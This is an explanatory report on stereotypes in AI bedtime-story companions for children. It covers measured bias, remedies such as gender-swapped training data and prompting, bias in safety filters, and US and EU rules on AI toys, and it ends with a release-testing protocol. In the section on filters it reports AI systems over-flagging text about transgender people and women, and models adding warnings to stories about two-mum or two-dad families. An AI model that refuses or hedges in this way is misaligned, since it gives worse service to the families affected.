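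The researchers compared more and less lifelike chatbots that repeated the same stereotype. Their results show that presentation can make a stereotype more convincing to some women, but not how much hearing it changes people's beliefs. We also can't infer much from them about five-year-olds, who have no settled political views. A plush toy with a voice and a name is far more lifelike than a typing animation, but we don't know whether that makes its stereotypes more convincing to children.

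*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, by Sim, Brigham and colleagues, reports three studies with 1,881 participants. The researchers simulated an image generator that responded to requests for occupations such as physicist. Depending on the group, the mix of men and women in the pictures followed the stereotype, was balanced or went against it. They found that biased output can affect people's implicit bias. An equivalent study of AI storytelling companions would use stories instead of pictures, with children as the participants.

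### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given children biased AI stories and measured whether their beliefs changed. *Once Upon a Bias* concludes that the stereotyping it measured "would have gradual effects on children", but this is an assumption. A related project, *Experts unite kids delight*, produced a web app in which children create AI characters. The app was designed to study the children's choices and the AI's pictures, not whether those pictures change what children think.

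The experiments with human-written stories can't fill the gap, because their stories were much more one-sided than most AI stories. In Block and colleagues' stereotyped version, both boys loved maths and both girls loved reading, whereas the language models in *Once Upon a Bias* added an average of about half an agency-related word to a son's story.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a companion gives the maths to a boy in 60% of its stories and to a girl in 40%, and that the effect on children depends only on this balance. In Block and colleagues' experiment, going from all-reversed to all-stereotyped stories raised scores by 0.49 standard deviations. Going from an even split to 60:40 is a tenth of that change, so it would raise scores by about 0.05 standard deviations.

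Researchers would need about 6,300 children in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The true effect could be larger if it builds up over hundreds of stories, or smaller if children stop paying attention to a familiar pattern. Some biases in AI stories are far more one-sided than 60:40. When models gave a talking dog a gender, for example, they nearly always made it male, so a much smaller study might detect what children learn from that.

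Deliberately giving children more stereotyped stories for months would be hard to justify. Researchers could instead give half of the families a companion as it is sold and the other half a version with more balanced stories. No child would then hear more stereotypes than the product already tells. The researchers would test the children's beliefs and choices at the start, after several months, and again some time after the stories stopped. They would also need to save the stories, with the families' consent, because each child would hear different ones. Few university labs could recruit 12,600 children for this, but a company that already sells a popular companion might be able to.

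## Ways to reduce stereotyping and how well they work

Developers can act against stereotypes through the text a model learns from, the instructions it receives, checks on its replies, and what they let parents see and change. Researchers have tested most of these kinds of remedies. Many improved the measure the researchers chose, but several also caused a new problem.

### Swapping princes and princesses

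In counterfactual data augmentation, software copies each training text, swaps a group detail such as gender, and adds the copy to the training data. For example, it changes "The prince rode to war, and the princess wept for her brother" to "The princess rode to war, and the prince wept for his sister." The software looks up each word in a list of pairs, but it also has to check the grammar, because "her" becomes "his" here but "him" in "the witch cursed her".

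The model then trains on both versions. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 inventors in a story collection were "he" and 30 were "she". The swapped copies reverse those numbers, so the enlarged collection has 100 of each, and training pushes the model towards an even split.

*Queens are Powerful too* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2019) compared swapping with two other remedies, using conversations from LIGHT, a text adventure game with a medieval fantasy setting. Crowdworkers had written the characters and acted out the conversations, and 73% of the gendered words were male. One remedy added more female characters and 507 conversations. The other gave each training reply a control tag, which marked whether it contained male words, female words, both or neither, so that a developer could later request one kind of reply.

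The published results cover four groups of replies. Weighting each group by its size gives these approximate overall rates:

| Who wrote the replies | Male words per 1,000 | Female words per 1,000 | Male share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13 | 5 | 74% |
| Model with no remedy | 24 | 3 | 88% |
| Model with swapped copies | 7 | 3 | 68% |
| Model with new material | 27 | 6 | 83% |
| Model with control tags | 17 | 5 | 77% |
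| Model with all three | 21 | 7 | 75% |

Swapping lowered the male share the most, but it did so by making male words rarer, while female words stayed as rare as before. The way the system chose its words may explain this. Suppose a model gives "king" a probability of 50%, "queen" 10% and "traveller" 40%. After training on swapped copies, "king" and "queen" have 30% each, so a system that favours the most likely wording writes "traveller". The neutral default similarly makes stories look more balanced without adding girls.

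The rows with control tags need careful reading because each tag in this test matched the reply a person had written, so the models were mostly reproducing people's skew as the tags instructed. When the team asked for both genders in every reply, about half of the gendered words were female. But gendered words then made up more than 9% of the text, over three times the rate for the model with no remedy, and the replies were less similar to the ones people had written.

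Collecting fairer material was also difficult. Dinan and colleagues told crowdworkers to avoid stereotypes and gave them examples such as a woman who explores unknown lands. The crowdworkers still wrote three times as many male characters as female ones, and the team had to leave the male ones out.

Using a language model to remove gender stereotypes from fairy tales can introduce new ones. *Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?* (Chance, Yin and colleagues, 2023) swapped genders in FairytaleQA with a fixed word list, and also had GPT-3.5 rewrite the passages. GPT-3.5 sometimes left "father" unchanged, and it treated "pink" and "blue" as words to swap. In one tale where the hero goes to war, it changed the plot so that the heroine who replaced him did not go.

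The researchers then trained a small model to answer questions about the tales. When trained on the original tales, it scored 65.3 out of 100 on unaltered stories and 64.4 on stories swapped with the word list. When half of the training text was swapped, it scored 65.0 and 65.1. Swapping therefore reduced the gap from 0.9 points to 0.1 and lowered the score on unaltered stories by only 0.3 points. However, the gap was already small, and answering questions is a different task from inventing a story.

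In a small test, GPT-3.5 wrote new stories inspired by either original tales or gender-swapped versions. One annotator read 30 pairs and gave the stories based on swapped tales an average of 5.7 out of 6, compared with 4.9 for the others. Fewer stereotypes account for less than a quarter of that difference. Fewer errors of logic account for the largest part, and there is no obvious reason why swapping genders should make a plot more logical. With only one annotator, the test is at most weak evidence that swapping improves the stories.

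### Training on text written for children

Another approach is to choose better training text. For *KidLM*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2024) collected about 50 million words from 21 sources that publish for children, such as news sites whose editors check every article. They used this text to continue training RoBERTa, an older language model that fills in missing words and does not write stories.

The first version of the model, KidLM, learned to restore words after the software hid 15% of them at random. For the second, KidLM+, the software hid 15% of very common words such as "the" and "she", 20% of other easy words and 25% of all other words. This was meant to make the model concentrate on the vocabulary that sets children's writing apart.

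To test for stereotypes, the researchers had each model complete the question "why are [group] so ...?" for 151 social groups. Another program scored how positive the answers were, from 0 to 100.

| Model | All groups | Gender | Religion | Political groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 20 | 32 | 11 | 23 |
| KidLM | 28 | 35 | 15 | 17 |
| KidLM+ | 62 | 76 | 57 | 49 |

The children's text alone changed these scores only modestly, and answers about political groups became more negative. The text did more to reduce toxic answers. About four-fifths of the total rise in positive answers came with the new way of hiding words.

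A positive answer can still be a stereotype. "Why are girls so pretty?", for example, would score well. KidLM+ also seems to produce pleasant words where they make no sense. Given a sentence about observers who hadn't stopped the bloodshed, with "bloodshed" hidden, it suggested "villagers", "goats" and "fun". For a sentence about captured ringleaders, it suggested tigers, dogs and mice. Nayeem and Rafiei regard such answers as simpler and free of stereotypes. But training may have made the model more likely to produce pleasant words whatever the subject, which would raise its score for every group without changing what it associates with each one.

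None of this tests who rescues whom in a story. The picture books and fairy tales researchers have measured give little reason to think text approved for children is free of such patterns. A developer would probably also need much more text than this to train a KidLM that could write stories.

### Asking the model to be fair

Instructions are much easier to change than training. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (Dimgba, Oba and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of asking for stories about people at work. The first was a plain request for 24 stories about one occupational group. The second also asked for an "equal and balanced" mix of genders and ethnicities.

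For the third version, the researchers counted the characters in the first batch, showed the model the totals and asked it to explain them. Claude, for example, blamed Western media and business stories for the totals among its manager characters. The researchers then put the model's explanation into a new request for balanced stories.

The table shows the share of 25 occupational groups in which the model wrote exactly 12 women and 12 men.

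| Model | Plain request | "Equal and balanced" | With its own explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

The explanation helped Claude, but Llama did better with the simple instruction. GPT-4 Turbo overshot when the request included its own explanation, writing more women than men in 68% of the groups and more men than women in none. The method worked more consistently for combinations of gender and ethnicity, where all three models moved closer to an equal mix.

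The explanation may not have caused these gains, because the third request also asked for gender balance within each ethnicity, which the second did not. A model's account of its own output is itself generated text and may have little to do with what caused the skew.

A larger problem for storytelling companions is that the models wrote all 24 stories, each one to three sentences long, in a single reply, so they could keep count of the characters' genders as they went. If a coin toss decided each character's gender, only 16% of batches would split exactly 12 and 12, so a model that produces this split in 84% of batches is probably counting. A companion can't balance genders across a batch in this way because it tells one story at a time, often with one hero.

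Software outside the model could instead choose the hero's gender at random before each story, unless the child has asked for a particular hero, and add the result to the model's standing instructions. Finke and colleagues used a similar method when they set the topic and style of each SimpleStories tale in advance. Random selection would control the share of heroines, but the model would still decide what they do. The developer could also randomize the hero's job or goal, though each added detail leaves less room for the child's own ideas.

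Instructions can also forbid particular stereotypes. In *Intersectional Storyteller*, Rajasekaran, Lewis and colleagues built a website where parents and teachers can request a story about a child of a given race and disability. The website sends GPT-4 a list of standards based partly on the views of Black, Taiwanese American and disabled authors. The team compared the website's stories with ones from plain ChatGPT 4o.

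The improvement was easy to see in a story about a Black superhero in Baltimore. ChatGPT described a city "plagued by crime and neglect", while the project's tool described streets full of music and laughter. In seven of eight stories, the tool met the team's general standards for writing about disability, but team members had written those standards and judged the stories themselves.

Instructions to avoid stereotypes sometimes had side effects or failed. When told not to stereotype a culture, the tool left culture out altogether unless the user mentioned a festival or custom. When told to avoid pandas, jade and dumplings in stories about Chinese children, it did, but two of the three stories now had a grandmother with no real part in the plot. All four main characters with cerebral palsy used wheelchairs, despite an instruction not to assume this. The project cites a figure of 40% to 50%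 for wheelchair use among people with the condition.

These failures suggest that a ban works best on things a model can recognise by name, such as pandas. "Don't use a token symbol of Chinese culture" is harder to follow because the model has to judge whether a grandmother, for example, belongs in the story. If grandmothers were banned too, the model would just replace them with another token symbol.

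If no method reduces stereotyping enough, a developer can withhold the product. *Playgrounds and Prejudices* (2024) describes a prototype that used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to draw characters for children's digital stories. The researchers had hoped to reduce stereotypes, but the pictures showed significant bias from the underlying model, so they decided children should not use the tool. A university team can withhold a product more easily than a company already selling toys.

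### Why a filter passes a biased collection

A filter that checks one story at a time passes all hundred stories in the earlier example, even though a boy finds the treasure in ninety of them. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) calls this a distributional harm, because it appears only across many outputs. A slur, by contrast, is an instance harm, which a single output can cause. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) gives another example, a program for fantasy stories that never writes a female villain.

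Making the filter stricter doesn't help. To reach an even split, it would have to reject 80 of the 90 stories about boys, so the companion would write five stories for every one that a child hears. Developers would also need to know about the skew beforehand, because the rejected stories would be no different from the ten stories about boys that the filter kept.

Human reviewers can also miss stereotypes when they check for offensive content. Three annotators checked the character descriptions in LIGHT, and just over 2% drew an objection from at least one of them. They accepted descriptions of a daughter who spends most of her time on chores, a village woman who washes and cleans all day, and a farmer's wife who helps him every day. Each could be a reasonable character on her own. The automatic toxicity score for the stories in *Biased Tales* was similarly low.

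Training a model to follow rules has the same limitation. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot that learned from people's judgments of whether it had broken specific rules, including one against stereotypes. A chatbot that kept this rule would never say that women make bad scientists, but it might still rarely mention a woman when asked about notable scientists. The researchers also found that this kind of training could amplify bias.

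### Whom strict filters remove

Filters can introduce their own bias if they flag text about some groups more often than others. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested seven filters on sentences from the web that mentioned people's gender or origin. Developers use four of these filters to clean training text, and the other three check a model's input and output. One of those three is a version of Llama Guard, the filter family that ELLA uses.

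Llama Guard flagged 38% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. It flagged 30% of mentions of women and 19% of mentions of men, and 96% of mentions of Central Americans and 7% of mentions of Western Europeans. The other two output filters also flagged the first group in each pair more often. Two linguistics students who read 500 of the sentences would have kept 91% of what the filters flagged.

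The filters may be reacting to other content in the sentences rather than to the groups themselves. The sentences came from the open web, where an advert for sex work is more likely to mention a woman than a man. The figure for Central Americans is so extreme that it may come from one common type of page. The 91% is not a general error rate, because the researchers deliberately gave the students many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

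*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) lists harmless sentences that Perspective, a tool for scoring toxicity, scored too high. One describes somebody who is "proud to be a mum to a beautiful gay son". The passage containing it scored 0.52 out of 1, so a developer who rejected everything above 0.5 would reject it. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found a similar pattern in a filter for captioned pictures, which excluded captions with LGBTQ+ words more often than those with other identity words.

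A filter can also exclude families because a customer's rules require it. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, trained models to follow whatever content rules a customer writes. Their test cases include an imagined publisher of children's books for Arab and Islamic regions, whose rules bar alcohol and LGBTQ content. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, reuse these rules, which require any family to be based on a relationship between a man and a woman. Their system scored 94.6 out of 100 at judging whether replies obeyed the rules in these test cases. Under the publisher's rules, a more accurate system would more consistently exclude families like that of a child with two mothers.

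Warnings and hedging can be signs of bias, as can outright refusals. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) asked models about books that people have tried to remove from American libraries, often because of LGBTQ+ themes or race. The models rarely refused, but they added warnings and hedged, and how much they did so depended heavily on how the question was worded. A companion might likewise agree to tell a story about two dads, but introduce it with a caution that it doesn't add to stories about other families.

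No test in this literature measures how often filters block minority families in children's stories. Matched prompts could be a simple way to measure this. A researcher would run the same bedtime story through a filter twice, once with "her mum and dad" and once with "her two mums", and repeat this with many stories and kinds of family.

### What a parent can notice

Companies may not be able to rely on parents to catch bias that other safeguards miss. *LLMs and Childhood Safety* (2025), a review of the risks, points out that parents have no built-in way to identify or reduce bias in what an AI tells their children.

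*StoryBuddy* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows how a system could give parents more control. The researchers interviewed ten families and designed the system with parents. The parents valued reading with their children but also wanted something to keep a child busy during a work meeting, so the system has two modes. In one, the parent reads with the child while the AI suggests questions. In the other, the parent chooses the types of question, picks from the questions the AI has written, adds follow-ups, and then leaves the child with an automated reader. A dashboard later shows how well the child answered.

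This lets a busy parent check the material in advance, which is an advantage over a toy that improvises. But the parent is checking the difficulty and interest of questions about an existing story. The test with 12 parent-child pairs measured the system's ease of use, not whether anyone noticed a stereotype. The automated mode is also most useful when the parent isn't listening.

A parent can learn very little about stereotyping from one story. In *Once Upon a Bias*, more than 98% of stories contained words for acting and achieving, and more than 98% contained words for caring, whether the child was a son or a daughter. A mother who checks whether her daughter's heroine does something brave will therefore nearly always find that she does.

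A lopsided choice of heroes is easier to spot, but doing so can take many stories. Suppose a father writes down whether each night's hero is a boy or a girl. If 90% of the app's heroes are boys, he needs about 12 stories for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If 70% are boys, he needs about 50, and if 60% are, about 200, which takes more than six months at one story a night. Few parents will keep such a list, and they may not be neutral judges either. The mothers whom DeLoache and colleagues recorded referred to nearly every animal of ambiguous gender as male.

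Parents also see only the stories written for their own children. A family with one daughter can't tell that a son would have heard different stories unless someone requests both versions and compares them. An app could help by adding a count of heroes, helpers and jobs to a dashboard like StoryBuddy's. After a month, a parent could see that the girls in the stories had mostly stayed at home, and ask for different ones. The company could find the same pattern much sooner, because it can generate 200 stories in an afternoon.

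## Rules and checks before release

In early December 2026, shops in California and New York can still legally sell teddy bears that use a language model to make up stories. Both states have passed bans, but the bans have not taken effect and do not mention stereotypes.

### Two bans on talking toys

California's ban covers any physical product that includes a "companion chatbot" and is designed or marketed for play by children under 16. The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces, defines such a chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 10, 2026, and it expires on January 1, 2031.

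The statute gives no starting date. *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (toynews-online.biz, 2026) gives January 1, which is almost certainly right because most California bills take effect on the January 1 after signing, as *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) notes about a related law. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk* (Office of Senator Steve Padilla) describes the ban as lasting four years, which fits 2027 to 2031.

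New York's ban on selling AI-enabled children's toys starts on February 22, 2027, 90 days after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on November 24, 2026. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the ban covers toys for children aged 12 and under and runs through 2031. But *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026) sets the expiry at five years after the starting date, so the ban should last until February 2032. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that a toy hurt anyone.

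Neither ban appears to cover apps that families install on ordinary phones, which leaves out story generators, the products whose bias researchers have measured best. A plush rabbit that plays recorded stories should also stay legal because it doesn't adapt to the child. A robot like ELLA is harder to classify because people checked its stories in advance but a model generated its replies live.

California also exempts some voice-activated speakers if they don't sustain a relationship or produce output likely to cause an emotional response. A good bedtime story is meant to cause an emotional response, so a speaker that tells stories may not qualify. Even then, the ban would apply only if the speaker counted as a toy.

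### Rules for apps and chatbots

Another California law, SB 1119, comes closer to dealing with bias. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). From July 1, 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new companion chatbot or an update that materially changes one. The statute ties these assessments to releases and doesn't require companies to publish them in full, although Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) describes them as annual and public.

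The assessment must summarize "any evaluation" of four kinds of harm: physical or financial harm, severe emotional harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and "adverse discrimination in violation of state or federal law". A story in which a girl bakes while a boy drives the fire engine is unlikely to break a discrimination law, but a companion that refused to tell stories about families with two mothers might, because those families would get a worse service. It is unclear whether a company must test for discrimination or only summarize the tests it has chosen to run.

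Some parts of Adam's Law could reduce stereotyping, though legislators wrote them for other reasons. Unless a parent changes the setting, a companion can't build on earlier conversations, so Mia's love of cooking wouldn't carry over to the next session. Companies must take reasonable steps to prevent excessive praise, which might stop a companion from calling "girls can't drive fire engines" a great idea. A company that relies only on public benchmarks must also explain why it did no other tests. This requirement is sensible because the short test in Lum and colleagues' study predicted bias in bedtime stories poorly.

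Independent auditors must check existing chatbots by January 1, 2029, but companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Many makers of storytelling apps are probably small enough to qualify, so they wouldn't need an outside audit until then.

New York passed a separate chatbot law in October. According to Xinhua, it bars companies from offering chatbots to users under 18 if the chatbots pretend to be human, build emotional dependency, encourage self-harm or have sexually explicit conversations.

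Federal law regulates the child's data rather than the story. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to online services for children under 13, including smart toys, as the National Law Review explains. Companies have had to follow its updated rules since April 22, 2026. The update adds biometric identifiers to the definition of personal information and requires a data retention policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Face New Enforcement Risks Under Kids’ Privacy Update* (2026). A company that saves real children's conversations to check for bias must meet these requirements, but it can test without any child's data by generating stories from invented requests.

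| American rule | Products | Dates | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 867 | Toys for under-16s with a companion chatbot | January 1, 2027 to January 1, 2031 | Not covered |
| California SB 1119 | Companion chatbots, including apps | Mostly from July 1, 2027 | Only illegal discrimination |
| New York toy ban | Chatbot toys for ages 12 and under | February 22, 2027, for five years | Not covered |
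| New York chatbot law | Chatbots used by under-18s | Signed October 28, 2026 | Not among the features reported |
| COPPA | Online services and smart toys for under-13s | Updated rules enforced since April 22, 2026 | Not covered |

More bans may follow. A Pennsylvania House committee held a hearing in September on a three-year pause, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Panel weighs 3-year pause on sales of AI-enabled toys* (2026). Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* mentions a federal bill and a failed one in Maryland.

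The European Union has no specific rule on stereotypes in children's stories. Its AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, but slightly biased word choice is very unlikely to meet that test. Developers of "high-risk" systems must examine their training data for bias, but a toy's AI normally falls into that class only if toy safety law requires an outside body to assess the toy. A new EU toy safety regulation, which applies from August 2030, makes children's mental health part of the safety assessment. Regulators would have to read "mental health" broadly for the assessment to cover stereotypes, such as what a toy's stories teach girls about inventors.

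Voluntary guidance deals with bias more directly. UNICEF's guidance on AI and children includes fairness and non-discrimination among its requirements. Escobar-Planas and colleagues consulted experts from several fields to adapt general principles for trustworthy AI to children's conversational agents. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, an Oxford team led by Ge Wang found that such principles are hard to put into practice for children, partly because they take little account of children's stages of development and too few evaluations focus on children. Developers who follow all of this guidance still have to decide what share of their stories should have heroines.

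### Whether such toys should be on sale

Supporters of a ban think companies should show that a toy is safe before children use it, and object to making children early test subjects for a technology whose behaviour even its makers can't fully predict. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reports that consumer advocates are urging states to ban the toys after tests found unsafe conversations and privacy risks. A California State Assembly analysis lists the state's pediatricians and the consumer group CALPIRG among the supporters of SB 867, which passed the Assembly 74 to 1.

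*SB 867* (2026), a fact sheet from Children Now, which sponsored the bill, describes a 14-year-old who took his own life after forming a romantic relationship with a chatbot. His death is a strong reason to worry about emotional dependence, but it is weaker evidence about a toy that tells stories to preschoolers, although younger children may also become attached.

Both bans are meant to allow time for study, but neither statute orders or funds any. In *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026), state senator Andrew Gounardes says the pause will let New York study how the toys affect children and develop safeguards. New York's statute also has no exemption for research, so it could stop a university there from building a storytelling robot to study its effects on children.

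The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that a ban is too broad and would deny children technology that might benefit them. The Mathemyths experiment offers some evidence of benefits, since children learned roughly as much mathematical language from the AI as from a trained adult. A child-development expert in Rosalsky (2026), *The Trojan Teddy Bear*, also sees real promise in the technology but warns that it could crowd out the human relationships children need most. The benefit depends on what the toy replaces, because most homes don't have a trained adult available every evening but often do have a parent.

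Some manufacturers distinguish systems built specifically for children from general chatbots inside soft toys. That distinction can hold for topics and vocabulary, but it is less convincing for stereotypes, because a children's product may still run on a general model, as StoryBee's apparently does, and stories written for children contain stereotypes too.

Industry groups also object to the cost of rules that stop short of a ban. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 1119, the American Innovators Network complained that the bill would burden startups disproportionately. The enacted law exempts small companies from the outside audit until 2032, but they must still do the risk assessment.

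Dangerous content is a much stronger reason to ban AI toys than stereotypes are. Even one explicit answer to a three-year-old is a serious failure, and testers keep finding such answers. A ban on toys would leave biased story apps on sale and remove companions that might have been fairer than the books a child already has. Allowing sales under conditions would suit the problem of stereotypes better, but so far no American state has made a test for them one of the conditions.

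### A release check for a small company

Suppose a company with six employees is about to release an app that makes up bedtime stories with children aged four to seven. The company can test the finished product for the main biases in a few weeks, with its standing instructions and filter in place. The limits below are only examples, because no research has established how much bias is harmless.

The company should write down its limits before generating any stories. Otherwise, a team that finds 63% of its heroes are boys may decide that 65% was always acceptable. Here, boys must make up between 40% and 60% of heroes when nobody has asked for a boy or a girl.

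To check the gender of heroes, the company combines twenty settings with twenty problems to make 400 different requests, such as one for a story about a lost kite on a farm. It generates a story for each request and counts how many heroes are boys and how many are girls. It records heroes without a gender separately and adds requests until 400 stories have a boy or a girl as the hero, so that a model can't pass by calling nearly every hero "it".

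If 212 of the 400 are boys, the share is 53%, and the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 400) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

The true share is therefore probably between 48% and 58%, and the product passes because that whole range is within the limits. With 400 stories, a product passes with any count from 180 to 220 boys. A perfectly balanced product would pass about 96% of the time, and one whose true share was 60% would pass only about 2% of the time. The rule is strict enough that a product whose true share was 55% would fail about half the time, even though 55% is within the limits.

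If a company passes any product that shows no statistically significant bias, a biased product is more likely to pass when the test is small. For example, if the company generated only 20 stories and 13 had boys as heroes, the difference from an even split would not be significant, although 65% of the heroes were boys.

The next test uses matched prompts to compare what the hero does in stories for daughters and sons. The company writes 40 requests, makes a "daughter" and a "son" version of each, and generates five stories per version, which gives 200 stories each for daughters and sons. Repeating each request shows how much the stories vary by chance.

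Two people should read every story and answer a plain question, such as whether the main character solves the main problem without being rescued. Word counts aren't enough to judge agency, since they barely matched readers' judgments in *Once Upon a Bias*. Before the two people read a story, software should replace the main character's name and pronouns with neutral ones, so that the readers' ideas about girls affect their answers less. If the two readers often disagree, the question needs rewriting. For stories about a particular culture, at least one reader should know that culture well.

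Suppose the hero solves the problem in 82% of sons' stories and 75% of daughters', and the company allows a gap of at most 10 percentage points. The measured gap is 7 points with a margin of error of 8, so the true gap could be anywhere from −1 to 15. The result is inconclusive, so the product hasn't passed. If the percentages stayed the same, the company would need about 1,430 stories of each kind to show that the gap was under 10 points.

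If two readers each spend a minute and a half on every story, they would need 20 hours in total for the original 400 stories and 143 hours for 2,860. A small company might reasonably choose a looser limit, as long as it chooses before seeing the results.

These margins are also too narrow, because they are calculated as if every story were independent, and five stories from one request will resemble one another. Resampling whole requests instead of single stories corrects for this. Using more requests with fewer repeats of each also helps.

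The same method works for families. The company can swap "her mum and dad" for "her two mums" in a prompt and compare how often the companion refuses or adds a warning. It can also check how often stories about a Middle Eastern family are set in a desert. It should repeat these tests in every language it sells the companion in.

To test how the companion behaves in a long conversation, the company can use the fire-engine story and have another language model play the child for 50 turns. It runs 100 conversations in which Ben drives "because girls can't" and 100 in which he drives because it is his turn. People then read the companion's replies and check whether it agreed with the claim about girls and what Mia did for the rest of the story.

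If the companion never agrees that girls can't drive in 100 test conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. (Dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.) At a 3% rate, if 10,000 children each made such a remark once, the companion would agree with 300 of them. The company should also compare the simulated child with a few recordings from families who have agreed to take part.

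If a companion fails a test, the company might choose heroes' genders at random or change the standing instructions. It then has to repeat every test, because a fix for one bias can cause another. It should use new requests, or its engineers may end up fixing only the stories in the test.

Generating new batches from the same product until one passes doesn't fix the product. If its true share of boys were 60%, it would have a 2% chance of passing in one attempt and about an 11% chance of passing at least once in five.

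A company should rerun its tests before a new model reaches children, because the new model can behave quite differently under the same instructions. A small company can't always keep the old model. Companies still building on GPT-4o, for example, will lose access to it in January 2027. Some test requests should stay the same each time so that the company can compare the two models. From July 2027, California will require a new risk assessment when an update materially changes a companion chatbot's performance, and the company could include these test results in it.

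### A reviewed library or live stories

Much of this work is unnecessary if the stories already exist. ELLA's 320 stories, at about 200 words each, total about 64,000 words, which one person can read in a little over four hours. The company can then count the heroes exactly. If there are 200 boys and 120 girls, an editor can balance the numbers by rewriting 40 stories, and switching to a new model won't change the stories.

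But a balanced library doesn't guarantee that each child hears a balanced selection. If families choose trucks for boys and princesses for girls, two children can hear very different stories from the same library. The company should also count the stories the app recommends and plays. If a model generates questions or praise about the stories, those replies still need the conversation tests.

Live generation can give a child a hero that the library lacks, but the company can test only a sample of the possible stories, and children will ask for things nobody thought to include. For a small company with customers as young as four, the benefit probably isn't worth the risk at first, because sampling would be the only check on stories that no adult hears.

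A company could also write requested stories overnight and have someone read them before the next bedtime. Sarah would have waited a day for her black mermaid, and the company could then have added the story to its library for other children. This works best for a small product. If 1,000 children each asked for a new 200-word story daily, reading them all would take more than 13 hours a day, or roughly two full-time jobs.
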